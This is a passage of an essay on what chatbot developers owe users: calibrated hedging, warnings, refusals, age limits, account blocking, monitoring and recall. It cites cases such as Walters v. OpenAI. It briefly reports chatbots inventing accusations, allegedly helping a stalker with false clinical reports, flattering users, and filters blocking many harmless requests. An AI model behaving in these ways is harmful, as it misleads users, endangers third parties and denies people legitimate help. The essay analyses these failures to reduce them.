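Warnings inside the answer can be more specific. A useful one for Pollard might have been "Entry rules depend on your passport and change often, so check the consulate's website before you fly." This would have given him a reason to doubt this kind of answer and a better source. In the October 2025 version of its Model Spec, the public document that describes how its models should behave, OpenAI (2025) allowed for a qualifier either near the doubtful part of a reply or at the end. When the reply gives a dose, the qualifier is probably better near the number, because a parent in a hurry may stop reading there.

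### Doubt in words and in figures

A developer can train the system to sound less sure when it is more likely to be wrong, instead of adding a warning. This relies on users noticing the difference in wording, and Steyvers and colleagues found that they do. The models' internal confidence also predicted their errors better than readers' judgment did, so wording that matched it should give readers some of that information. Wording that sounds equally sure whatever the internal confidence misleads readers, because they respond to tone.

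OpenAI's 2025 document ranks the possible results of a reply. A confident right answer is best, followed by a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer and, worst of all, a confident wrong one. The ranking does not settle when to hedge, because the system does not know whether it is right. That depends on the stakes. Let *q* be the chance that an answer is wrong, *s* the harm that hedging prevents when it is wrong, and *h* the cost of hedging when it is right, such as the user's wasted time. Hedging is worthwhile if

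*q* × *s* > (1 − *q*) × *h*

For a film recommendation, *s* and *h* might be about equal, so the system should hedge only when it is more likely wrong than right. If a missed flight is 50 times as bad as a needless look at a consulate's website, the system should hedge about visas whenever the chance of error exceeds 2%. For a child's dose of medicine, a ratio of 200 to 1 seems modest, and it puts the threshold at 0.5%.

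OpenAI similarly says, without the formula, that a model should state its uncertainty whenever this would, or should, change what the user does, and do so more explicitly where a mistake could cost money or cause injury. Because of the words "or should", the rule also covers a user who has already booked a flight and may ignore any doubt about the visa, but still ought to hear it.

The company's examples also include a bad hedge. If a user asks why one firm wants to buy another, a model should give the reported reasons and add that neither firm has confirmed them, which separates what is known from what is guessed. It should not reply that it is hard to say and all just speculation, because that leaves the user with nothing to check.

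A percentage can be more informative than "I think", which one reader may take as 60% and another as 90%. But OpenAI's 2025 guidance was to avoid percentages unless the user or the company building on the model asks for them. One decent technical reason for caution is that the weights a model gives to possible next words are not the chances that its statements are true. In the invented visa example, a weight of 55% on "do" was not a 55% chance that Australians need no visa, since the sentence could have continued "do need one".

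A developer can check whether the system's confidence figures are accurate by collecting 1,000 answers that the system marked as 90% certain and counting how many are right. If only 700 are right, the figure is worse than a vague phrase, because it looks like a measurement. A safer figure would come from the developer's own tests, for example "In tests, 91 out of 100 answers about entry rules were correct." This figure would be the same for every visa question, so it could not show users which answers were wrong, but it would correct their confidence in the system's answers on that subject, as the argument for the duty requires.

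### Links to sources

Links are supposed to let users check an answer without finding a better source themselves. They work only if the linked page supports the answer and the user opens it.

Ghosh and colleagues argue that a chatbot's references can contain errors and misattributions that are hard to detect, and that including references may strengthen the impression that the system has already checked its claims. Clarke adds that users cannot see which texts a model drew on for a particular response. So even a genuine link may lead to a page that covers the same subject but is not the source of the statement.

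Google puts AI-written summaries, called AI Overviews, at the top of many search results. In a German case, people who searched for either of two Munich publishers together with the word "scam" got a summary that wrongly linked the publishers to scams, according to the University of Technology Sydney (UTS, 2026). The summary cited sources, but *Google Found Responsible for AI-Generated Search Results* reports that the Munich Regional Court noted that they did not support the summary's claims. Readers who saw the links but did not open them had more reason to believe the summary than if it had cited no sources.

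Developers can have software check whether a linked page contains the claim, and remove the claim if it does not. Quoting the relevant sentence beside the answer would also help, because the user would not have to open the link. One line from an official page on entry rules would probably have helped Pollard more than a dozen links.

### Declining to answer

Declining to answer is the only method that works even on users who ignore every warning. OpenAI ranks giving no answer above giving a wrong one, even if the wrong one is hedged. If someone sends a blurry photograph of a pill bottle and asks what the pill is for, OpenAI wants the model to say that it can't read the label and ask for the drug's name. Either guessing that the pill looks like ibuprofen or simply refusing to answer would break OpenAI's rule.

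Declining to answer withholds right answers as well as wrong ones. The system that can detect 70% of its errors also doubts 10% of its right answers. If it declined whenever it had doubts, then out of 1,000 answers it would withhold 35 wrong ones and 95 right ones. Putting warnings on those 130 answers instead would keep the right ones available, but some users would act on the wrong ones anyway. Declining is therefore better where an error could injure someone and another source is close at hand, such as the label on a packet of painkillers, but worse where the user has nobody else to ask.

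### Changing the style

Making chatbots seem less human looks like a weak way to lower their authority, because a machine-like style made little difference in Cheng and colleagues' experiment. A less human persona may still be worth having for other reasons, such as reducing emotional dependence.

Shorter answers are more promising, since experiments by Steyvers and colleagues and by Hackenburg and colleagues both suggest that length makes a system more persuasive. A system that answers a visa question with two sentences and a link will probably be less convincing when it is wrong. Some users want the explanation, but they can ask for it.

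Developers can also train systems to agree less. Under OpenAI's 2025 rule, the facts in a reply should not change with how the user phrases the question. A developer can easily test this by asking "I don't need a visa for this trip, do I?" and "Do I need a visa for this trip?" several hundred times each and comparing the answers.

### Steps that make users think first

The last method is to give the user a small task before showing the answer. Before it gives a dose, a chatbot could ask the parent to type in the child's weight and the strength printed on the bottle. This gets the parent to pick up the bottle and gives the system facts it would otherwise have to assume. The chatbot could also ask users for their own estimate first. A parent who has just typed "5 ml" will notice if the chatbot answers 10 ml, but one who sees only the chatbot's figure may never think of 5 ml.

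This keeps the user's own reasons under consideration. In an experiment, Klingbeil and colleagues found a benefit from staying engaged with the reasoning, which gives the idea some support. But their result does not prove that an extra step would make careless users engage, since they might type anything to get past it.

This step takes users' time, and how much depends on where the developer puts it. In the earlier example, 100,000 parents a month asked about doses, and 1,600 children got a wrong one. A ten-second step would take those parents about 280 hours. If it halved the number who act on an answer without checking it, it would prevent 800 wrong doses, at about 20 minutes of parents' time for each. If a system had 40 million conversations a day, adding the same step to all of them would waste 111,000 hours daily, mostly in conversations about things like recipes and emails.

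### What OpenAI's policy requires

OpenAI published a new version of its Model Spec on 29 October 2026 and described it in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*. The new version organises the rules around five values. One is honesty and transparency, which includes being truthful about what the model is unsure of, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026). Another is human agency, meaning people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves.

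Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, quotes a passage that allows a model to raise overlooked consequences and "help the user reflect", but not to treat its own prediction of what the user would decide as the user's decision. That supports a short prompt to check the packet and rules out withholding an answer on the grounds that the user would be better off without it. Mowshowitz complains, however, that many of the new examples have obvious answers and so teach little about difficult cases. One difficult case is how much doubt to state about a dose that is 99% likely to be right.

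There are reasons not to rely too much on the Model Spec. KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026) quotes OpenAI's admission that its models "do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec". In addition, the rule about expressing uncertainty in the 2025 version was a guideline, the document's lowest level of authority. Mowshowitz describes guidelines as weak defaults that context can override. An airline that wanted its chatbot to sound sure of itself could therefore have told it to.

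The new version also drops most of the detailed guidance on style and, as KIberblick reports, leaves style more to users' preferences. Users tend to trust a chatbot more when it agrees with them, so a company that follows their preferences may create a system that they believe too much.

In March this year, OpenAI updated a ChatGPT model to reduce "unnecessary" caveats, according to its *Model Release Notes* (2026), but in August it added a section called "Be clear about capabilities and limits" to the Model Spec. The two changes are compatible if the caveats were on answers that were almost always right. Whether a caveat is unnecessary depends on how many users act on errors once it is gone, and the notes don't include that figure.

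### *Walters v. OpenAI*

In court, a warning can help the company that gave it. The leading American example began in May 2023, when Frederick Riehl, the editor-in-chief of AmmoLand.com, was writing about a lawsuit by the Second Amendment Foundation, a gun-rights group, against Washington state's attorney general. AEI's *Outcome in Precedent-Setting Libel Case Against OpenAI is Good Public Policy* (2025) describes what happened. Riehl pasted parts of the complaint into ChatGPT, which summarised them accurately. He then gave it a link to the whole document, and ChatGPT replied that it could not access the internet or read documents. He tried the link twice more, and ChatGPT then produced a summary in which the complaint accused Mark Walters, a radio host, of embezzling the foundation's money.

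The complaint made no such accusation. When Riehl asked for news reports on the case, ChatGPT gave September 2021 as its knowledge cutoff, long before that suit was filed. Riehl, who sat on the foundation's board, was suspicious of the accusation and knew within 90 minutes that it was false. Walters still sued OpenAI for defamation. Gibson Dunn (2025), the law firm that defended OpenAI, calls it the first case of its kind against an AI developer.

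Judge Tracie Cason of the Superior Court of Gwinnett County, Georgia, ruled for OpenAI on 19 May 2025 without a trial. She gave three main grounds:

- The output did not state "actual facts" to a reasonable reader in Riehl's position, who had seen repeated disclaimers and knew from experience that ChatGPT made things up.
- Walters had not shown fault. He offered no evidence of what a reasonable company would have done differently, and the judge rejected his argument that it was negligent to release ChatGPT at all, knowing that it would make mistakes. That would have been strict liability under another name.
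- Walters could recover no damages. He had admitted that he suffered no actual harm.

In *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination*, the law professor Eric Goldman says he thinks little can be learned from the case because it was so weak. But he points out that if disclaimers like these are enough to defeat a defamation claim, nobody will be able to bring one over a chatbot's inventions. AEI approves of the ruling because it gives companies a reason to warn users and reduce errors, and journalists a reason to check.

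Companies do have an incentive to warn, but it may produce the wrong warnings. A company that wants protection from lawsuits will want every user to have seen a warning about every answer, and a standing notice is the cheapest way to do that. A warning that appears on 13% of answers protects the company less, because a plaintiff will sue over an error that the warning missed. Users, however, benefit more from the selective warning than from the standing notice. AEI's point about reducing errors is stronger, since OpenAI's work on that was part of why Walters could not show fault.

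The warnings were also probably not what protected Riehl, although they may have helped. ChatGPT's reply that it had no internet access was about as specific and timely as a warning can be, yet he kept trying the link. *Georgia Court Dismisses Defamation Suit Against AI Developer OpenAI* (Dori, 2025) reports that the court cited expert testimony that his "choice to ignore ChatGPT's warnings" had contributed to the false output. He became suspicious because of what he knew about the foundation, and he sat on its board. Most users don't have that kind of inside knowledge, and Pollard asked about visa rules because he had none.

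The Munich court took a different view of warnings in June 2026. It rejected Google's argument that users know better than to trust AI blindly and can check the summaries. It also held that a disclaimer telling users to verify the information did not protect Google, ASIS International reports. The ruling is preliminary, and Google plans to appeal. The two decisions do not strictly conflict, because Cason considered one unusually well-informed reader, while the Munich case concerned searches for a publisher's name, which anyone might make. Together they suggest that the *Walters* defence gets weaker as the audience gets wider.

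*Walters* has not ended such suits in the United States. In July, a Delaware Superior Court judge refused to dismiss a claim in *Starbuck v. Google LLC* (2026) over what Google's AI had written about the activist Robby Starbuck. According to Claims Journal (2026), Starbuck also alleges that Google deliberately built a bias against him into its model, and says he learned this from the chatbot itself. So a person may give some of a chatbot's statements authority even while suing over others.

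### Whether warnings only move the blame

OpenAI's terms of service instruct users not to rely on its systems as their only source of truth and to evaluate every output for accuracy. Knowing Machines' *Walters v. OpenAI* reports that, in the lawsuit, the company also pointed to terms that make users "responsible" for what ChatGPT writes for them, and described ChatGPT as a private drafting tool. Critics can fairly say that a warning used this way does nothing to make users safer and treats the developer's error as the user's carelessness.

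The criticism applies only to some warnings. A warning is fair only if the user can do what it requires with reasonable effort. A parent can read a packet in a minute, but anyone who could follow the instruction "Evaluate every output for accuracy" on every subject would hardly need the chatbot. It is fair to tell lawyers to check the cases they cite, because they have the databases and a professional duty to use them.

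Even a fair warning does not replace the developer's duty to correct the system. ASIS International reports that the Munich court thought it important that only Google could correct the system behind its summaries. If a developer knows that its chatbot gets a particular dose wrong in 2% of trials, it should fix the error, and a warning is at best a stopgap. On Kiener's view of responsibility, a user's carelessness does not make the developer any less answerable either.

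Another complaint, that people ignore warnings, is a good reason to doubt standing notices but a weaker reason to doubt rare ones. Users see standing notices hundreds of times with answers that turn out to be fine. But if a warning appears on one answer in eight, and more than a quarter of those answers are wrong, users who check will often find a mistake and learn that the warning is worth reading. A developer that adds warnings to safe answers as a precaution undermines this effect.

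The complaint that a confident-sounding product contradicts its own warnings is harder to answer. Users read one grey line under the chat box and thousands of words of assured prose above it. Riehl received an explicit statement that ChatGPT could not read the document, followed by a summary of it. The eight states that sued OpenAI in October complain that it presents ChatGPT as "trustworthy and reliable", which is hard to reconcile with terms that advise against relying on it. The developer can answer this complaint only by changing the prose or the advertising, because a more prominent warning would make the contradiction more obvious.

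Too much stated doubt also harms users. Suppose a system gives correct advice about when to call an ambulance 97% of the time, and its users would be right 80% of the time on their own. If a frightening warning makes half of them ignore the advice and rely on their own judgment, the share who do the right thing falls from 97% to 88.5%. This is a serious objection to putting warnings on everything, and OpenAI was right to worry about unnecessary caveats. But developers would still have a duty to match the system's stated confidence to its accuracy, because that duty would require them to make the ambulance advice sound sure.

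### When a warning is enough

A warning fulfills the developer's duty if it reaches users when it matters and changes what they do, and if neither the product's design nor its advertising contradicts it.

A warning in the terms of service fails the first condition, because almost nobody has those terms in mind when asking a question. So does a warning at the start of a conversation that turns to medicine forty messages later. Pollard needed the warning with the answer, while he could still apply for a visa.

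The second question is factual, and a developer can answer it with an experiment. It can recruit volunteers, give them questions with answers that include some known to be wrong, show the warning to a random half, and count how many in each group check before they decide. If the warning lowers the share who act without checking from 80% to 70%, about 300 people in each group would usually be enough to detect the difference, a trivial expense for a company with millions of users. The developer should also count how many people reject right answers, because otherwise a warning that made people distrust every answer would seem to work.

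The third condition requires looking at the whole product. Advice to read the packet meets the condition if the dose above it is visibly marked as uncertain, but probably fails if the company's advertisements show a parent getting a dose from the chatbot and going back to bed. A deployer's advertising counts too, so the developer should use its contract to stop an airline from promising "instant, reliable visa advice".

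On this test, the warnings in *Walters* were timed well enough, but they did not change what Riehl did next, and the summary that followed contradicted them. They were still good enough for a court that had to decide whether one sceptical reader had taken a statement about somebody else as fact. A user who believes the answer and acts on it needs more protection than that. If a developer tries several warnings about children's doses and none of them gets enough parents to check, showing the best one does not meet its duty. The developer should stop the system from giving those doses until the system is accurate enough to need no warning.

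## Restricting who may use a system and for what

A restriction limits who may use a system, for what subjects, or under what supervision. For example, a developer might stop its chatbot from giving medicine doses for children. A restriction can protect people who would have ignored a warning, but it also limits people who would have used the system safely, so a developer needs a good reason to impose one.

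One good reason to restrict use, rather than rely on a warning, is that the harm would be grave or irreversible. If a warning halves the number of people who act on wrong answers, half the harm remains, which may be tolerable for missed flights but not for deaths. Another good reason is that the user can't check the answer, which is usually true of a seven-year-old. Warnings also fail when the person harmed is not the user. A warning lets users decide which risks to take, but a stalker's victim never sees it, and the stalker may not care.

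### Age limits

To apply an age limit, a developer has to find out how old a user is. It can ask the user, estimate their age from their behaviour or face, or check an identity document. It can then block a child, ask a parent for consent, or switch to a version made for children. Asking is easy but often fails because children lie. Identity checks are harder to fool, but adults have to hand over their documents too.

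*Actions Speak Louder Than Chats* (Figueira, Chamarthi and colleagues, 2026) tested what five popular chatbots do when the user is evidently a child. The companies behind ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini, Meta AI and Perplexity prohibited users under 13, except that Google allowed them to use Gemini through parent-supervised accounts. The researchers wrote messages in the style of children aged 5 to 11, with misspellings. Some stated the child's age or school year, while others only hinted at it, for instance by asking for help with simple sums.

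In 1,050 experiments, the researchers asked the chatbots to estimate the user's age. When the messages included the age, the chatbots were right 93% to 99% of the time. When the messages contained only hints, accuracy rose from 19% to 42% as the conversation went on. None of the chatbots blocked a child, and some insisted that the user was not a child while replying in childish language.

The conversations averaged fewer than five exchanges, so a slower check outside the chat might have caught some of these users later. But when a user says they are seven, a company can act on that without estimating their age. American law may even discourage companies from finding out users' ages, because the federal law on children's privacy covers only services aimed at children and services with "actual knowledge" that they are collecting a child's data. A company that doesn't check may hope to escape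 the law. Figueira and colleagues built a demonstration chatbot that enforces an age limit, so technical difficulty is a poor excuse.

### Character.AI and limits on functions

A developer can also remove one function and leave the rest of the product running, as Character.AI did for users under 18. On 29 October 2025, the year after Megan Garcia sued over her son's death, the company announced that it would end open-ended chats for these users by 25 November (Nolan, 2025, *Character.AI bans teens from talking to its chatbots amid mounting lawsuits*). Until then, they could chat for up to two hours a day. The age limit affected about 10% of the app's 20 million users (SiliconANGLE, 2025).

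The company said regulators had asked how open-ended chat might affect teenagers "even when content controls work perfectly". So it limited teenagers' use of open-ended chat, without trying to predict which messages would do harm. This is a sensible response to unforeseen outputs, because a teenager who cannot open a chat will not receive the harmful messages that a filter misses because its makers did not think of them.

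Limiting one function often fails because another does much the same thing. The Kentucky Attorney General complained that Character.AI had removed only one feature for minors and that they could still use a new one called Stories. Bloomberg Government's *Character.AI Age Limit Sparks Doubt It Will Solve Chatbot Issues* (2025) reports that child safety advocates praised the removal, but that it raised questions about the planned age checks and wider harms from chatbots.

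A voluntary limit also lasts only as long as the company wants it to. After Character.AI filed for bankruptcy, 40 attorneys general warned the court that a buyer could reverse the limits (Illinois Attorney General, *Attorney General Raoul Seeks Consumer Protections in Character.AI Bankruptcy*, 2026). A limit set by law would still apply after a sale. The British government plans to require chatbots to keep children out of features "specifically designed to enable sexually explicit interaction", according to the law firm CMS. Teenagers could still use mainstream chatbots for everything else.

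### Blocking a dangerous user

Developers can exclude people they know to be dangerous, whatever their age. In April 2026 a woman suing as Jane Doe alleged that ChatGPT had fuelled her ex-boyfriend's delusions about her. She said it had also written false clinical reports portraying her as abusive, which he had sent to her family, friends and colleagues. She also alleged that he had used ChatGPT to encode a death threat to her family, according to The Volokh Conspiracy (2026), a legal blog.

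The day after she sued, Jane Doe asked for an emergency order and faster access to evidence (*Plaintiff Jane Doe's Ex Parte Application*, 2026). On 13 April Judge Harold Kahn of the San Francisco Superior Court ordered OpenAI to keep the man's account locked until a hearing on 6 May and to give her lawyers his chat logs, according to Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says* (2026).

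OpenAI had already suspended the account on 8 April, the day it says it first learned of the situation. But Doe alleges that OpenAI's automated system flagged the account for "Mass Casualty Weapons" and deactivated it in August 2025. She says a human reviewer decided the next day that this was a mistake and restored the account, although the logs named people the man was targeting. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Accused of Pushing Stalker's Delusion Through ChatGPT* reports that the suit also accuses OpenAI of failing to act on an abuse report from Doe and of not warning the people named in the logs. Kahn's temporary order did not settle who was right.

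A developer can block an account based on evidence about the user, without predicting what the chatbot will write. So the defence that nobody could have foreseen the output is weak once a company has good evidence that a user is dangerous. But blocked users can open new accounts or borrow someone else's. Doe therefore also asked the court to make OpenAI stop the man from opening new accounts and tell her if he tried to get back in, according to The Decoder's *Stalking victim sues OpenAI claiming ChatGPT fueled her ex-partner's delusions*.

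If Doe's version of events is accurate, the software was right to lock the account and a person overruled it. Reviewers need that power because automated flags can be wrong. But mistakenly restoring an account could lead to another person's death, which is far worse than keeping a harmless user out of ChatGPT for another week. When a flag is this serious, a company should require a second reviewer to agree before it restores the account.

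### Limits on subjects

A developer can train a system to decline a subject, or run a separate program that detects the subject and stops the reply. Doe also asked that OpenAI prevent ChatGPT from writing psychological diagnoses of identifiable people. That limit would have protected her whichever account the man used, but a broad version would also affect a daughter who asks whether her father's forgetfulness could be dementia. A narrower version could let ChatGPT discuss the symptoms but not write a document that looks like a clinician's report.

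Limits on subject can fail because users can bring up a restricted subject in unexpected ways. AI Dungeon, for example, was a fantasy adventure game, but players got it to talk about any topic. A limit is more reliable if the software also checks the finished reply, since a dose or a diagnosis looks much the same however the user asked for it.

### Settings, supervision and gradual release

Some restrictions limit where people can use a system. A school might allow an AI tutor only in class, where a teacher can notice problems, but this restriction fails if pupils can open the same tutor at home. Dekker, Bredeweg and colleagues (2025) write in *Ethical procedures for responsible experimental evaluation of AI-based education interventions* that fully automated educational games already exist but have no formal role in schools because they do not yet achieve what a curriculum requires.

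Required supervision means that a qualified person must check an output before anyone acts on it, and it fails when that person stops checking. Courts already expected lawyers to verify their own briefs when Steven Schwartz filed one that cited invented cases. Dekker and colleagues would tighten the rules as supervision decreases. They divide educational AI into six levels of automation and recommend gradual testing for the lower three, where teachers keep control. From level four, where teachers hand some of the oversight to the software, they would make gradual testing compulsory and have researchers ask about problems instead of waiting for reports.

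In a gradual release, the developer opens the system to a small group, watches what happens and then lets more people in. Microsoft instead opened Tay to the public all at once. Suppose an unforeseen failure occurs in one conversation in 100,000 and the developer takes a week to discover it. With the 40 million conversations a day used in earlier examples, a full release would cause 2,800 failures in that week, while a release to 1% of users would cause 28. Discovery may take longer with fewer cases, but the benefit would disappear only if it took a hundred times as long. The method works badly if the first users are unlike the later ones, for instance if they are all adults who enjoy testing software.

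### A release as an experiment on the public

Medicines are normally released gradually. Philosophical Disquisitions (2016), a philosophy blog, observes that a revolutionary cancer drug would have needed a decade of trials, whereas Steve Jobs could just launch the iPhone, although its effects on society were uncertain too. The blog is discussing *An Ethical Framework for Evaluating Experimental Technology* (van de Poel, 2015), which argues that introducing a new technology is an experiment on society whether or not anyone calls it that. Van de Poel calls a technology experimental if people have too little experience operating it to judge its benefits and risks directly. Miller and colleagues say that Tay clearly fits this definition.

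Van de Poel begins with David Collingridge's dilemma. While a technology is new, people can easily change it but don't know its effects. By the time they know the effects, they may depend on it too much to change it. Van de Poel prefers to introduce a technology in small steps, monitor it and adjust, whereas the usual response is to try to predict the effects earlier. He thinks prediction will always miss some of them and can draw attention to thrilling but unlikely disasters, such as tiny robots that consume the planet.

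Doctors who experiment on people need their informed consent, but van de Poel doubts that this rule can work for technology. People cannot be informed about risks that nobody knows. It may also be impossible to identify everyone affected, and requiring everyone's consent would give each person a veto, however much others stood to gain. A chatbot user who clicks "I agree" has not consented to an unknown kind of harm, and other people in that user's life who may be affected have not agreed to anything.

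He therefore goes back to four principles behind the medical rules: avoid harm, do good, respect people's autonomy and be just. He compares these with the Nuremberg Code, the Helsinki Declaration and the American rules on research with human subjects to derive sixteen conditions for acceptable experiments with technology. The table applies some of these conditions to general chatbots, which he did not discuss.

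| Condition | How a general chatbot fares |
|---|---|
| Developers first use other reasonable ways to learn about the risks | Partly. Developers test before release, but the tests miss rare failures and long conversations. |
| Someone monitors the risks and protects privacy | Monitoring is easy on the developer's own servers. Privacy is harder. |
| Those in charge can and will adapt or stop the experiment | They can. Whether they will depends on the company. |
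| They scale up deliberately | They could, but a company can also open a chatbot to millions of people in a day. |
| The people affected are informed | Partly. Most notices say that errors happen, but not how often. |
| A democratically legitimate body approves | Usually not. The company decides, within whatever law exists. |
| People can withdraw | Users can. Someone like Jane Doe cannot. |
| Vulnerable people get extra protection or stay out | Poorly, judging by the audit of age limits. |
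| Harm is reversible or compensated | Partly. A company can repay lost money, though product liability law often does not require it to. Nobody can reverse a death. |

Van de Poel expects that there will be good reasons to override some conditions in some cases, so a chatbot that fails one may still be acceptable. The conditions about vulnerable people and withdrawal seem the hardest to override, because they protect people who did not choose the risk or could not understand it.

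Some uses of a technology can remain experimental after the public has used it for years, as Van de Poel's example of nuclear power suggests. After fifty years, people have plenty of experience running reactors but hardly any storing waste for 10,000 years. Similarly, developers know a lot about how chatbots handle recipes and emails but little about what happens to a child who confides in one for ten years. They should treat that use as an experiment even if the rest of the product is familiar.

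Monitoring also creates a risk, because the records it produces can be sold. The assets in Character.AI's bankruptcy sale included chat histories from more than 21 million American accounts, over 2.1 million of them belonging to minors, according to Giella in *List of States Sounding Alarm on AI Company Selling Kids' Data*. The data also included risk scores the company had assigned to flagged users. The states objected that a buyer would not have to honour requests to delete any of this. A developer that monitors people for their safety should delete the records once they are no longer needed for that purpose, because it cannot guarantee how a later owner will use them.

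### How much testing a use needs

Van de Poel does not ask developers to show that the benefits of a new technology outweigh its risks, because they rarely know enough to do the sum. But they can often do a rougher one. Let *b* be the average benefit of using the system, compared with what the user would have done without it. Let *h* be the harm from a failure, and *p* the unknown chance of one. On average, the use does more good than harm only if

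*b* > *p* × *h*, or *p* < *b*/*h*

The developer doesn't know *p*, but after *n* tests without a failure it can put a rough upper limit of 3/*n* on it. To be reasonably confident that *p* is below *b*/*h*, it needs 3/*n* < *b*/*h*, which means

*n* > 3*h*/*b*

The benefits and harms below are invented.

| Use | *b* | *h* | Highest acceptable failure rate | Clean tests needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
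| A recipe | €0.50 | €5 | 10% | 30 |
| Whether a traveller needs a visa | €1 | €1,000 | 0.1% | 3,000 |
| A child's dose of a painkiller | €2 | €20,000 | 0.01% | 30,000 |
| Which cleaning products are safe to mix | €1 | €1 million | 0.0001% | 3 million |

Suppose a developer has run 50,000 tests on each subject without a failure. It can open the first three uses but not the fourth, cleaning products, where a failure would do more harm and the acceptable failure rate is therefore lower. The true rate for cleaning products may be zero, but 50,000 tests are too few to show that it is low enough.

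Limits should therefore depend on how much harm a use could cause rather than on which errors a developer predicts. The potential harm is easier to know, since chlorine gas is just as poisonous after the developer updates the model, while the failure rate may change with every update. Even good forecasts of failure rates can be wrong by a factor of ten, but the harms in the table differ by a factor of 200,000, so a rough estimate of the harm is usually enough to rank the uses. A limit on a whole subject also covers errors that nobody predicted.

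A limit based on stakes can be temporary. The developer can lift it after enough tests without a failure, or add supervision so that fewer tests are needed. If a pharmacist catches 90% of wrong doses and the check costs €1 per answer, the highest acceptable failure rate rises from 0.01% to 0.05%, and the number of failure-free tests needed falls from 30,000 to 6,000.

The formula can't handle new types of harm, because nobody knows *h* for them either, so developers need gradual release and monitoring for those. It also adds up benefits and harms regardless of who receives them. If a stalker gets the benefit and the victim suffers the harm, no failure rate above zero is worthwhile for the victim. Van de Poel's condition that hazards and benefits be fairly distributed is a reason to demand a much lower failure rate when outsiders bear the risk, but giving every such outsider a veto would rule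 out cars as well as chatbots.

### What restriction costs

Every limit stops some good uses. Jones reports in *Teens are upset that they can't speak to Character.AI chatbots anymore* that some of the app's most active teenage users were distressed when they lost their chats. Their distress could mean that the app was helping them or that they depended on it too much, and probably both were true of some. Common Sense Media, which reviews products for families, thinks that Character.AI may help with loneliness but considers the evidence shaky. In this case the benefit *b* is as uncertain as the risk, so developers shouldn't assume it is large or zero. Developers can reduce the shock of a restriction by phasing it in, as Character.AI did with its two-hour limit, and by telling users where else to find support.

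Adults may also object that a company has no business protecting them from themselves. This is a good objection when the risk falls on a competent adult who understands it, and a specific warning is then usually better than a restriction. The objection has no force when the danger is to someone else, and little when the user is a young child. It is also weaker when the developer has no idea how often the system fails, because adults can't make an informed choice without knowing this. A company may reply that it can decline to offer a service, as any shop can, but this reply is weaker if people depend on a few chatbots for information and all of them refuse.

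Restrictions can also drive people to worse systems. If a rival app does three times as much harm per user, a restriction increases total harm once more than a third of the excluded users move there. Companies can use this argument too easily, since each can point to a worse competitor. The arithmetic is still right, and it is a reason to prefer laws that bind all companies, like the British plan, over voluntary limits. It is also a reason to leave excluded users something useful, such as a version made for teenagers.

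The most common problem with restrictions is probably that they block harmless requests. Suppose one request in 10,000 is dangerous, and a filter stops 90% of the dangerous requests and 1% of the harmless ones. Out of a million requests, it stops 90 dangerous ones and 9,999 harmless ones, or about 111 harmless requests for each dangerous one, even though it classifies about 99% of all requests correctly. Age limits have the same problem if they depend on estimating a user's age from hints, since the chatbots in the audit by Figueira and colleagues never got more than 42% of those estimates right.

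Whether this is acceptable also depends on how much harm the dangerous requests would do. If a harmless answer is worth €1, the filter costs about €111 in lost answers for each dangerous request it stops. That is cheap if the request would have helped someone poison a neighbour, but expensive if it would only have produced a rude poem. A developer can lower the cost by withholding only the dangerous part of an answer, such as the exact dose, and by letting users appeal refusals. The developer should also have people review a random sample of refusals, because users who give up after a wrongful refusal rarely report it.

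## Correcting and withdrawing a system after release

Restrictions do little about a type of harm that nobody has thought of, but a developer can still notice such a harm early and stop it. The number of people harmed by an unforeseen fault is roughly

*r* × *N* × (*t*₁ + *t*₂)

where *r* is the share of conversations that end in harm, *N* the number of conversations a day, *t*₁ the days until the developer notices, and *t*₂ the days it then takes to stop the harm. If nobody predicted the fault, the developer could not have lowered *r* on purpose, but it can lower *N* by releasing gradually and the two delays by watching closely. In the earlier example of 40 million conversations a day, a fault in one conversation in 100,000 harms 400 people daily. A developer that takes 30 days to notice and two to act lets 12,800 people come to harm. One that takes two days to notice and one to act lets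 1,200.

When a developer says that it could not have foreseen an answer, it gives a reason why it should have been monitoring the system. The AI Act relies on similar reasoning. According to its *Recital 155*, developers of high-risk systems should monitor them after release so that they can learn from experience and correct faults in time.

Monitoring can replace only part of the duty to predict, because it does not protect the first people harmed. It is a poor substitute for testing when a single failure could kill someone or when an inexpensive test would have found the fault.

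### How developers watch a system

The cheapest method is to let users report bad answers. If 1% of the 400 people harmed each day complain, the developer gets four reports on the first day. But users have to recognise the harm, and Pollard didn't learn that the answer he got was wrong until he was at the airport. Users may also like the fault, as people liked the flattering chatbots in Cheng and colleagues' experiments. Reporting intrudes little on users' privacy because they choose to send the conversation, though it may describe other people who didn't agree to share it.

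Staff can also read a random sample of conversations. If they read 2,000 a day, they will find a one-in-100,000 fault about once every 50 days, which is far too slow. But if a fault affects one conversation in 100, they will see about 20 cases on the first day, even if users are happy with the answers. Sampling is therefore best for common faults that nobody complains about. It intrudes more on privacy, since staff read about the illnesses and marriages of people who never asked for help. Removing names helps, but the remaining details may still identify someone.

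A classifier, a program that sorts text into categories, can check every conversation. Suppose it catches 90% of the 400 harmful ones and wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest. It would then flag 360 harmful conversations and about 40,000 harmless ones a day, and the same staff would need 20 days to read them. The daily count may be more useful than the individual flags. If it jumps from 40,000 to 44,000 after an update, the developer should investigate the update. The developer can detect this jump without anyone reading a conversation.

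Classifiers mostly detect the kinds of harm their developers anticipated. They also scan everyone and can attach a sensitive label to an innocent person's account, like the risk scores in Character.AI's bankruptcy sale. A flag protects people only if someone acts on it, and Adam Raine's parents and Jane Doe allege that OpenAI failed to do so.

When a developer finds a harmful answer, it should save the full conversation, the model version and the standing instructions. Without this record, it may never be able to reproduce the fault. These records are especially revealing because they link a private conversation to an injury, so the developer should limit who can see them. It should share only the type of harm with other companies, which is enough for them to foresee harms of that kind.

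A deployer may hear of a failure before the developer does. Passengers who miss a flight because of advice from an airline's chatbot will complain to the airline, so the developer's contract should require the airline to pass those complaints on.

### Ways to take a system back

Pausing a feature means switching it off while the developer repairs it. Rolling back an update restores the previous version. Retiring a model ends its use permanently, usually because a newer one has replaced it. A recall covers products that customers already have.

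The AI Act gives "withdrawal" and "recall" special meanings. The European Commission's *Article 3* defines withdrawal as preventing a system in the supply chain from being made available on the market. Recall covers getting a system back from deployers, taking it out of service or disabling it. Switching off a hospital's chatbot remotely would therefore be a recall, even though the hospital returns nothing.

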